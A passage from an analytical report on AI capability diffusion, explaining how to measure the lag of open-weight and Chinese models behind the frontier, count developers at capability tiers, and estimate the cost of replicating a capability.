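| Missing evidence | How to code an untested model | "Unknown", not "below the tier" |
| Review | When to add a harder tier | When an open-weight model passes |

The result can change depending on whether the budget is set in tokens or money. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with the Claude model.

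A relative tier uses a reference model, a distance and a date instead of an ability and a pass mark. For example, a tier could be "at least 90% likely to be within eight ECI points of the best publicly released model on 31 December 2030".

The "unknown" code for missing evidence matters most in biology, where a coder would probably have to use it for many open-weight models. Coding those models as "below the tier" would make the capability look rarer than the evidence shows.

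## Measuring the lag behind the frontier in months

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag behind the frontier by four months on average. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations compared different groups of models, on different tests, by different rules. A scenario author also has to choose the groups, tests and rules.

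### The procedure

1. Choose the two groups, for example open-weight and closed models, or Chinese and American ones.
2. Choose the scale, which can be a single capability tier or an index such as the ECI.
3. Choose the dates: the day on which to measure, and the event that counts as reaching a score, such as the release of a model.
4. Find the best model in the trailing group on the day of measurement.
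5. Find the first date on which the leading group reached that model's score. The lag is the time since then.

In symbols, let *C*(*t*) be the highest score that the leading group has reached by date *t*, and *O*(*t*) the highest that the trailing group has reached. Then

capability gap = *C*(*t*) − *O*(*t*),

lag = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the earliest date with *C*(*s*) ≥ *O*(*t*).

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, each group's scores form a staircase. The gap is the vertical distance between the staircases, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

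With a single tier, the lag is fixed once both groups have reached that tier. With an index, the lag grows by one day each day until the trailing group releases a better model, and then it drops. An author using an index therefore has to specify whether a lag applies at release, on a fixed date or on average over a period.

This calculation measures how long ago the frontier was at the trailing group's current level, but not how long that group will need to reach today's frontier. That wait could be longer or shorter than the last one, depending for example on whether followers can still train on the leaders' outputs. An average of only the completed waits will also tend to be too low, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished.

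### A worked example

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its estimate, so anyone can reproduce it. It uses the ECI to compare open-weight models, the trailing group, with closed models, the leading group, and measures the lag between their release dates.

On 28 May 2026, the open-weight model with the highest score was Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April. It scored 151.60. The best closed model before mid-November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.21. The first closed model in the table to score above 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45, so the lag is measured from that date.

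| Date | Lag | Best closed model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2026 | 153 days | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | 6.13 points |
| 23 April 2026 | 156 days | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | 7.75 points |
| 28 May 2026 | 191 days | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | 7.75 points |

The gap and the lag change with different events. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the gap grew by a quarter overnight, but the lag grew only by the three days that had passed. Over the following five weeks, the gap stayed the same and the lag grew by more than a month.

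Missing scores could change the result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August 2025, has no ECI score. If it would have scored above 151.60, Kimi's lag at release was 262 days instead of 153. DeepSeek V4 Pro, published four days after Kimi K2.6, has no score in the table either, and a high enough score would have shortened the lag. A coder should therefore record that no earlier *scored* model passed the level.

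### Why four months becomes six

The 1.85-point difference between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. Epoch's interval for Kimi runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so the two models might be equally capable.

Nobody can measure a model's general ability to a tenth of a point, but a difference that small can also change the lag by weeks if scores are treated as exact. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.22, 0.09 points more than OpenAI's o3-pro from June 2025. The first closed model to beat it was therefore GPT-5, from August 2025, and its lag at release was 173 days. If Kimi K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point less, the lag would have been counted from o3-pro's release and would have been 231 days.

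Epoch deals with this by counting an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better. It repeats these steps for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. It takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It draws benchmark results at random from its full collection, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score from the new selection. Each selection is called a bootstrap sample.
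3. Within each sample, it compares the open-weight model with each closed model that once held the top score.
4. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up with that closed model.
5. It finds the most recent date on which the leading model passed this test, and counts the days since then.

The lag is the average over all the days. Comparing models within the same sample matters because their scores tend to move together. If a sample leaves out a test on which both models do badly, both scores rise and the comparison is still fair.

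The 5% rule is generous to the trailing group. Suppose an open-weight model beats a closed one in 80 samples out of 1,000. It counts as having caught up, even though the closed model is better in about 92% of the samples. Epoch found that its estimate of the lag would grow from four months to six if it required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's. On these figures, closed models have been clearly ahead of today's best open-weight model for roughly four months and probably ahead for roughly six.

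The 5% rule shortens the measured lag when evidence is poor. The score of a model with few benchmark results varies a lot between samples, which makes it easier for the model to win 5% of them. If a coder compares two countries and one country's models have had much less testing, the rule could make that country look closer to the frontier than it is.

Measuring the capability gap requires no such rule. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and recalculating the average from the published scores also gives about 8. This provides a rough check on the lag. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the closed frontier rose by 9.35 points in 259 days, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate. An author who wants to know when followers actually match a level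 should probably use six months for early 2026 instead of four.

### The estimates so far

Several newer figures are available. Raschka used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to measure how far behind the frontier each major open-weight model was on the day its developer published the weights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimates the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The table also includes the study of 17 benchmarks from the start of this report.

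| Source | Period or date | Trailing group | Leading group | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models | Most capable models | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US models | 16 benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 months |
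| Study of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | Task length | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release |
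| Raschka | 1 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 175 days at release |

All of these concern general ability. On cyber alone, Barry found six to seven months.

Epoch's two estimates of the open-weight lag, first three months and 7 points, then four months and 8 points, shouldn't be read as a trend. The first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months, and Epoch recalculated the scale in between. In its October 2025 scores, the step from o3 to GPT-5 was nearly 6 points (144.16 to 150.00). In the May 2026 scores, the same step is less than 3 points (147.27 to 150.00). Because the size of a point differs between editions, a coder should take both scores in any comparison from the same edition.

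Other evidence on the trend is mixed. The study of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind at release, a longer lag than that of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) or Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 (64 days). Most of the difference between these findings probably comes from the choice of tests, and a scenario author shouldn't assume a trend in either direction.

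### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag differently. Raschka's 64 days is the lag at release, while Epoch's four months is an average over every day in the period. Suppose that open-weight developers release a new leading model every four months, and that each is 64 days behind the frontier when it appears. The lag then grows from 64 days to about 184 before the next release, and averages about 124 days, or four months. This schedule is hypothetical, but it shows that the two figures are compatible.

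The groups also differ, since CAISI compares countries and Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons often involve the same models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a closed Chinese model would be in CAISI's trailing group and Epoch's leading one. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December, and it was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. For an American agency that may not use Chinese models, the relevant lag was therefore about six months.

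Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's results, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | A mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
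| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Translating software into another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |

One explanation is that developers train their models to do well on public tests. Epoch considers this plausible for open-weight models and warns that its own estimate may be too low as a result. But the tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. The mathematics and science questions are easy for current models, and two models that both score above 90% have little room to differ. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by the most on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI took from a university's training platform.

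Percentages understate the gap between models on easy tests. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 has odds of 24 to 1 of answering correctly and V4 Pro has odds of 9 to 1, a ratio of about 2.7. On the hacking puzzles the ratio is about 5. The gap on the puzzles is therefore about twice as large, whereas the raw percentages make it look six times as large. This is a good reason to calculate lags on a scale based on odds, as CAISI does.

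Private testers can also accidentally overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, they often run open-weight models through other companies instead of the developer's own service, and those companies' versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the same tests for every period. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark is a product of its time. A test from 2023 can't distinguish between the best models of 2026, since all of them pass it. But if an analyst uses new tests for each period, a change in the measured lag could come from the tests. Indices such as the ECI are a compromise that links old and new tests through the models that took both, but this requires assuming that one number can summarise a model's ability.

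CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows how that number can hide differences between tasks. CAISI tested the model in November 2025 and did not estimate a lag in months, but its results put some limits on it. On a test of software repair, Kimi scored 56.2%, below the 66.7% of Claude Opus 4, which was 168 days older. Kimi's lag on that test was therefore more than five and a half months. On a mathematics competition, Kimi scored 93.1% and beat both Opus 4 and GPT-5, so it had no measurable lag behind either.

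### Criticism of the eight-month estimate

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how American and Chinese AI compare. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article also notes that CAISI shows the gap between the two countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it staying about the same.

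The second criticism is about the trend, so it doesn't refute the eight-month estimate, since the lag could have been eight months for the whole period. CAISI's later results don't fit steady widening either. It estimated that the next Chinese model it evaluated, GLM-5.2, was only about six months behind overall.

CAISI's methods address some of the suspicion about its evaluation. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, which largely resolves the concern about badly hosted models, at least for that test. It also published its statistical model and the rule for weighting the results.

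A critic could still question the weighting. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and the tests within each area equally. On the nine tests in its results table, this would give half the total weight to PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst compared with GPT-5.5. Equal weights are reasonable, and CAISI could not have known the results when it chose the tests. But an analyst who cared mostly about science and mathematics would find a much shorter lag. CAISI also set its budgets in tokens. A limit in dollars would probably have shortened the lag as well, because DeepSeek's tokens are much cheaper.

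Outsiders can't repeat the private tests, so they have to trust CAISI to some extent. The study of 17 benchmarks, which has no connection with the US government, found a similar lag of 8 to 10 months on a different mix of mostly private tests. This is the best evidence that CAISI's estimate isn't just political. I think eight months is a sound estimate of how far V4 Pro trailed on hard, unfamiliar tasks, but a poor estimate of how far it trailed on tasks for which developers openly compete.

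### When progress speeds up

A lag in months represents more ability when the frontier is moving faster. As an approximation,

capability gap ≈ lag × speed of the leading group during that lag.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) illustrates how much the speed can change. Writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain analysed loss figures that Pachocki (2026) had just published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

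A hypothetical follower repeats OpenAI's progress exactly six months later. The figures come from multiplying this lag by the two speeds.

| Date | Lag | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6 months | 0.011 |
| May 2026 | 6 months | 0.045 |
| August 2026 | 6 months | 0.078 |

The gap takes six months to reach its new size because the follower is still repeating the leader's slow period while the leader is in the fast one. To keep the gap at 0.011 after the change, the follower would have to cut its lag from six months to about 26 days.

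The same rule works for task length, which grows by doubling. Mozilla converts its lag of 4.4 months into a ratio of 1.74, meaning closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, so the ratio is 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8.

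Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that every gap in AI grew sevenfold in 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss. A company with GPT-4o but not o3 would have been 22 points behind on a capability index.

The general indices also did not speed up in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend while two capability measures, one of them the ECI, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A scenario set that uses the ECI as its scale should use the ECI's speed rather than the sevenfold figure.

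Progress on other measures has sped up, though at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models. A scenario author therefore can't assume a constant rate of progress on those measures either.

How long the capability gap stays wider also depends on whether 2026 brought a lasting increase in speed or a single jump. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it was a jump, because OpenAI fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and benefited from two years of delayed research at once. If so, the gap would widen for a while, then shrink as followers made the same improvements. If the higher speed lasts, a follower with a constant lag would stay further behind in ability permanently. The loss data alone can't yet distinguish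 the two cases, because the fast period is less than a year long.

Each scenario in a set therefore needs to specify how fast the frontier moves as well as the lag in months. The 18-month lag of open-weight systems in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario would be about 20 ECI points at the speed of 13 points a year calculated above, and about 40 if the frontier moved twice as fast.

### Unreleased models

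Every estimate in the table of lags is measured from the date a leading model became available to users. Developers finish their models before then, and some models never become generally available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and its May table has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first given only to selected defenders.

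It is best to treat unreleased models as a separate frontier with its own lag. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A follower finishes an equally good model in September and publishes it in October. Three different lags describe these events:

- **Release to release** is six months. This is the time for which customers could get the ability only from the leader.
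- **Completion to completion** is eight months. This is the leader's real advantage in development, and it matters most in a race.
- **First completion to open release** is nine months. This is the period that Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

The lag between when the leader and the follower finish comparable models equals the lag between their releases, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. If both groups delay release equally, the two lags are the same. If the leader delays and the follower releases immediately, the follower will look closer than it is. A leader that starts holding its models back for longer can seem to lose ground while its real advantage is growing.

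Outsiders rarely know these delays. OpenAI's loss data are an exception, because Pachocki included an internal model. He wrote that publishing the measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which helps explain why companies seldom do it. METR marked the internal model with a different symbol on its chart and left it out of the speed calculation. Scenario authors would do well to copy this, since mixing released and unreleased models in one series could create a jump that reflects only a change in disclosure.

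Forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, examined a METR chart that includes some of Anthropic's unreleased models. Two unreleased versions differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. This is one person's reading of a chart with few details, and it compares versions that probably came from the same pretraining run, so it can't show how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one.

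A coder should record the lag between released models as a number and the lag between internal models as a range, or as "unknown" where developers have disclosed nothing. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, the public waits about six months for systems that the government already has. The lag between released models could still be close to zero, so a coder would have to use the internal frontier to measure the public's delay.

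## Counting the actors at a capability tier

A lag in months measures how long the first follower took to reach a tier, but not how many others have reached it since. In May 2026, seven developers in two countries had a model that scored at least 150 on the ECI, and anyone with enough hardware could run one of those models. The number of actors at that tier was therefore two if an author counts countries, seven if they count developers, and too large to count if they include everyone able to run such a model.

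### Developers, states and holders

| Count | Who is in it | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Organisations that have trained a qualifying model | Who could take the lead if the leader paused? |
| States | Countries with at least one such developer | Which governments could restrict development by law? |
| Holders | Everyone able to run a qualifying model on hardware they control | Who could misuse the capability without a supplier noticing? |

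A single release can change the counts of developers, states and holders by very different amounts. Before 20 April 2026, only five developers in Epoch AI's table had reached 150, all of them American. That day Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which raised the totals to seven developers and two states. Moonshot also published its model's weights, and the table lists no other open-weight model at that level. Its release therefore added only one developer, but it expanded the holders from a few companies to anyone with the hardware.

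Hardware limits who can run such a model. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the series, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each, so an ordinary laptop can't run it. Nobody can count the private copies, but a coder can count the companies that host the model for customers. Epoch's table includes results for other open-weight models that come from versions hosted by Fireworks, Together and Novita. The number of hosts is a minimum for the number of holders, and a coder should probably estimate the total only to an order of magnitude.

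Counting developers also requires rules for adapted models and joint projects. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model. If a model like that reached the tier, it would be best to credit the organisation that did the pretraining, because a company that only adapts models may be unable to produce the next one. Joint projects, such as GLM-4.6 by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, should count once.

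When counting states, the main difficulty is deciding which country a subsidiary belongs to. Epoch lists DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, under the United Kingdom and Google DeepMind's Gemini models under the United States, although Google owned DeepMind the whole time. A coder who mixed the two conventions could record the UK as losing a developer even though no developer had moved.

### A count from the May 2026 scores

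The table gives each developer's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's May 2026 data, down to the last developer whose confidence interval reaches 150.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 155.79 to 167.47 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 154.43 to 164.92 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 153.09 to 164.09 |
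| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 151.48 to 163.68 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.20 | 154.28 | 147.97 to 160.74 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 148.44 to 159.28 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.16 | 147.01 to 159.05 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 147.55 to 157.07 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M2.5 | 147.44 | 143.57 to 154.27 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | 143.27 to 152.46 |

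Seven developers score at least 150, and Z.ai falls 0.06 points short. The four developers that score at least 155 are all American, so raising the threshold from 150 to 155 removes China from the count of states.

The intervals make both counts much less certain. Four developers have an interval entirely above 150 and ten have one that reaches it, so the count at 150 could be from four to ten. At 155 it could be from one to eight.

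These ranges probably overstate the uncertainty, because the models' scores tend to move together between bootstrap samples. Even GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes at 150, has an interval from 146.38 to 157.62. A coder with access to the samples could define the tier as "at least as capable as GPT-5" and check how often each model beats GPT-5 within the same sample.

Scores can also cross a threshold when the models haven't changed, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly and new results for some models can move the scores of others. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI gives Muse Spark 154.57 and GLM-5.1 150.67, so Meta drops out of the higher tier and Z.ai joins the lower one. Google DeepMind stays in the higher tier by 0.07 points. A count should therefore come with the edition it uses and a range, such as "seven developers, May 2026 edition, plausibly four to ten".

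Missing scores also affect the count. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had no scores in the May edition but have 149.73 and 153.19 in the later one. Highly specialised models can score low on the index despite being very capable in their field, so a count based on it could omit a company that leads in biology, for example.

### Why counts rise at a fixed tier

The number of developers at a fixed tier almost always grows, because developers keep improving and those that have qualified still count. A relative tier moves up with the best model, so its count rises only if more developers keep pace. The next table shows the difference, using counts calculated for this report from Epoch's May 2026 scores. The relative tier includes developers within eight points of the best model, because eight points was the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

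| Date | Developers at 140 or above | Developers within 8 points of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 | 2 |
| End of June 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| End of 2025 | 8 | 5 |
| 28 May 2026 | 10 | 6 |

From mid-2025 to May 2026, the first count doubled and the second rose by one. Most of the newcomers had reached a level that the leaders had already passed, so a scenario author who used only the fixed tier might wrongly conclude that twice as many actors were competing at the top.

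Membership of the relative tier can also change while the number of members barely changes. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Meta and Moonshot joined the group and DeepSeek dropped out. Recording the names as well as the number would be useful, especially if the scenario is about particular countries.

Ranking models is a poor basis for counting the actors at a capability tier. Epoch AI uses the term "frontier models" for those that were in the top five by training compute when they were released. That works for choosing which models to study, but the number of models in the top five stays the same however concentrated the industry is.

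### Tallies and forecasts based on training compute

Many published counts use training compute instead of test scores, partly because some laws do. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

In a tally from about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. By this report's count from Epoch's list, they came from only 12 developers in four countries: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level.

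Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch often has to estimate it. If Epoch knows the size of the model and its dataset, or the hardware and training time, it can calculate the compute. Otherwise it may estimate the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Revisions can be larger than that. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the tally to 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the May 2026 table, which moves the model above the next threshold, 10<sup>26</sup>.

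Even perfect estimates of training compute would be a poor guide to who has a capability. Mistral Large used about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and scores 121 on the ECI, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about half as much and scores 148. A count of models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP therefore includes Mistral Large but misses the more capable Kimi K2.5.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass such thresholds. Kumar and Manning project the world's total computation for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They then allocate 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divide that among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute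 thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from investment in the largest training run and the number of models released each year.

| Forecast | Models counted | By | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | End of 2026 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| Epoch AI | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
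| Kumar and Manning | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | New models within a factor of ten of the largest | During 2028 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

Kumar and Manning project a rising number of models above fixed training-compute thresholds, but they expect the number within a factor of ten of the largest model's compute to stay at about 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Part of this difference arises because the fixed-threshold counts are running totals, while the relative counts cover a single year's releases. But the difference remains when both are counted yearly, since their median totals imply about 22 new models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

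The two forecasts agree closely about the start of 2027, but this is weak confirmation because both extrapolate from the same Epoch database. Kumar and Manning also checked that their intervals contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data that included those years, so this was an easier test than a real forecast. The database also covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or expensive to train. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but only 156 of them met its criteria.

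The biggest problem for a scenario author is that these are counts of models, not developers. In Epoch's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep investing at the largest scale, yet 61 models are above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030. That count is not a sign of wide diffusion, because the leading edge in this scenario is nearly a monopoly.

Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Later evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a few organisations increasingly dominated the frontier. Of the three newcomers, only xAI had a model above 140 in Epoch's May 2026 scores.

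### The effective number of actors

A plain count treats a giant and a newcomer as equals. The effective number of actors corrects for this by using each actor's share *s<sub>i</sub>* of something that matters, such as computing power:

effective number = 1 / Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the computing power. The squares of their shares add up to 0.30 (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), so the effective number of companies is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. With four equal companies, it would be exactly 4. If one company had 85% and the other three had 5% each, it would be about 1.4.

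Often only the leader's share is known. If that share is *m*, the effective number lies between 1/*m* and 1/*m*<sup>2</sup>. In *AI 2027*, for example, the White House considers a transfer of data centres that would give OpenBrain 50% of compute. The effective number would then be between 2 and 4, no matter how many small developers remained.

Kumar and Manning reason similarly about the largest model's share of a year's training compute. If the largest run takes 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can.

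The effective number can depend heavily on how shares are measured. Measuring shares by each developer's number of models in Epoch's tally of 33 gives an effective number of about 7.3, compared with a plain count of 12 developers. But a company can raise its share of models by releasing more versions, so shares of compute are better for questions about who can build models. The effective number is also unsuitable for questions about misuse, because a criminal group with one copy of a dangerous model has almost no share by any measure.

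### Actors that depend on each other

The same event may force several companies to stop or lead them to change course. According to Stanford HAI, almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. A scenario with seven developers could therefore be as vulnerable to an earthquake or a blockade there as a scenario with one.

An author can allow for this by choosing an event, treating all the companies it would affect as one company, and recalculating the effective number. The table does this for the four companies above, labelled A to D in order of size, using dependencies invented for illustration.

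| Event | Companies merged | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator asks each company to pause | None | 3.3 |
| A stops D from training on A's outputs | A and D | 2.6 |
| An investor who controls B and C gives them a common policy | B and C | 2.4 |
| The foundry that makes everyone's chips closes | All four | 1 |

Merging actors treats them as completely dependent on each other, so the resulting counts are lower limits. If A cut D off, D would keep the model it already had and lose only a source of future improvements. Existing chips would also keep working after the foundry closed. An investor with a 5% stake in each of two companies might have no influence over either, in which case there would be no reason to count them as one actor.

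Of these, dependence on a teacher model (another company's model whose outputs are used for training) is the hardest to establish from outside. If a coder suspects dependence that isn't public, they should count the companies separately and note the suspicion.

### When to use a count

Counting developers works well for race scenarios, as long as the tier is defined relative to the leader. Going from zero close rivals to one matters more than going from five to six, because a single close rival is enough to make pausing risky for the leader.

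Counting actors is also useful when planning agreements. If every party checks every other, *n* parties need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 checking arrangements, which is 6 for four developers, 21 for seven and 45 for ten. The number of parties would matter less with a shared inspectorate, which would need only one arrangement with each developer. A regulator planning its staff might want the number of models instead, since each one may need its own evaluation.

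A count of developers is misleading when the weights are public. In May 2026, a pact among all seven developers at the 150 tier could not have recalled the downloaded copies of Kimi K2.6. A pact at the 155 tier would have been far easier to enforce, because that tier had four developers, one government and no open-weight model yet.

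## Estimating the cost of replicating a capability

How long a tier stays at four developers depends largely on how much a fifth would have to spend to join. That cost varies greatly with how the fifth developer gets the capability.

| Cost | What it covers | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| First developer's full cost | Research, failed runs, staff, hardware and the final training run | A company reaching a tier that nobody has reached |
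| Follower's training cost | Training an equally good model with current methods | A company that builds its own model later |
| Distillation cost | Buying a stronger model's outputs and training on them | A company that can use a leader's model |
| Cost per completed task | Running an existing model until it succeeds | Anyone with a copy or an account |

The first developer's full cost, though not itself a replication cost, shows how much a newcomer might save. Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This covered all of the company's models, and presumably serving its customers too, so no single capability cost that much.

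AISI measured the cost of cyber tasks that two models solved reliably. Each task cost about $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A scenario author needs the follower's training cost to estimate how many companies could compete with the leader, but the cost per task matters much more for estimating how many attacks a criminal could afford.

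### What published training costs leave out

A published training cost is usually the price of computing time for the final run. For example, Pilz and colleagues cite at least $4.6 million for GPT-3, which covers cloud compute but not failed runs, staff or hardware purchases. Companies spread these costs over several models, so there is no obvious way to assign them to one. A rental price includes only a small share of the hardware's purchase price.

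Experiments are probably the largest omission. They account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can skip some of the leader's failures because the leader has already shown what works. Even so, MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Staff costs also vary by country. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

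DeepSeek's cost estimate of $5.6 million for its V3 model is disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it misleading in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), because it leaves out the cost of data that they say DeepSeek took from American models.

A coder should record the cost of the final run separately from the cost of the whole programme. If experiments cost two to four times as much as the final run (an illustrative range), a programme with a $5.6 million final run would cost about $17 million to $28 million before salaries.

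### The access effect and the performance effect

In Pilz and colleagues' model, introduced at the start of this report, better hardware and algorithms have two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance that every actor, including the leader, can get for the same money.

The table uses invented scores to show both. It assumes that spending ten times as much adds 10 points and that costs fall tenfold each year.

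| Training budget | Score today | Score in one year | Score in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
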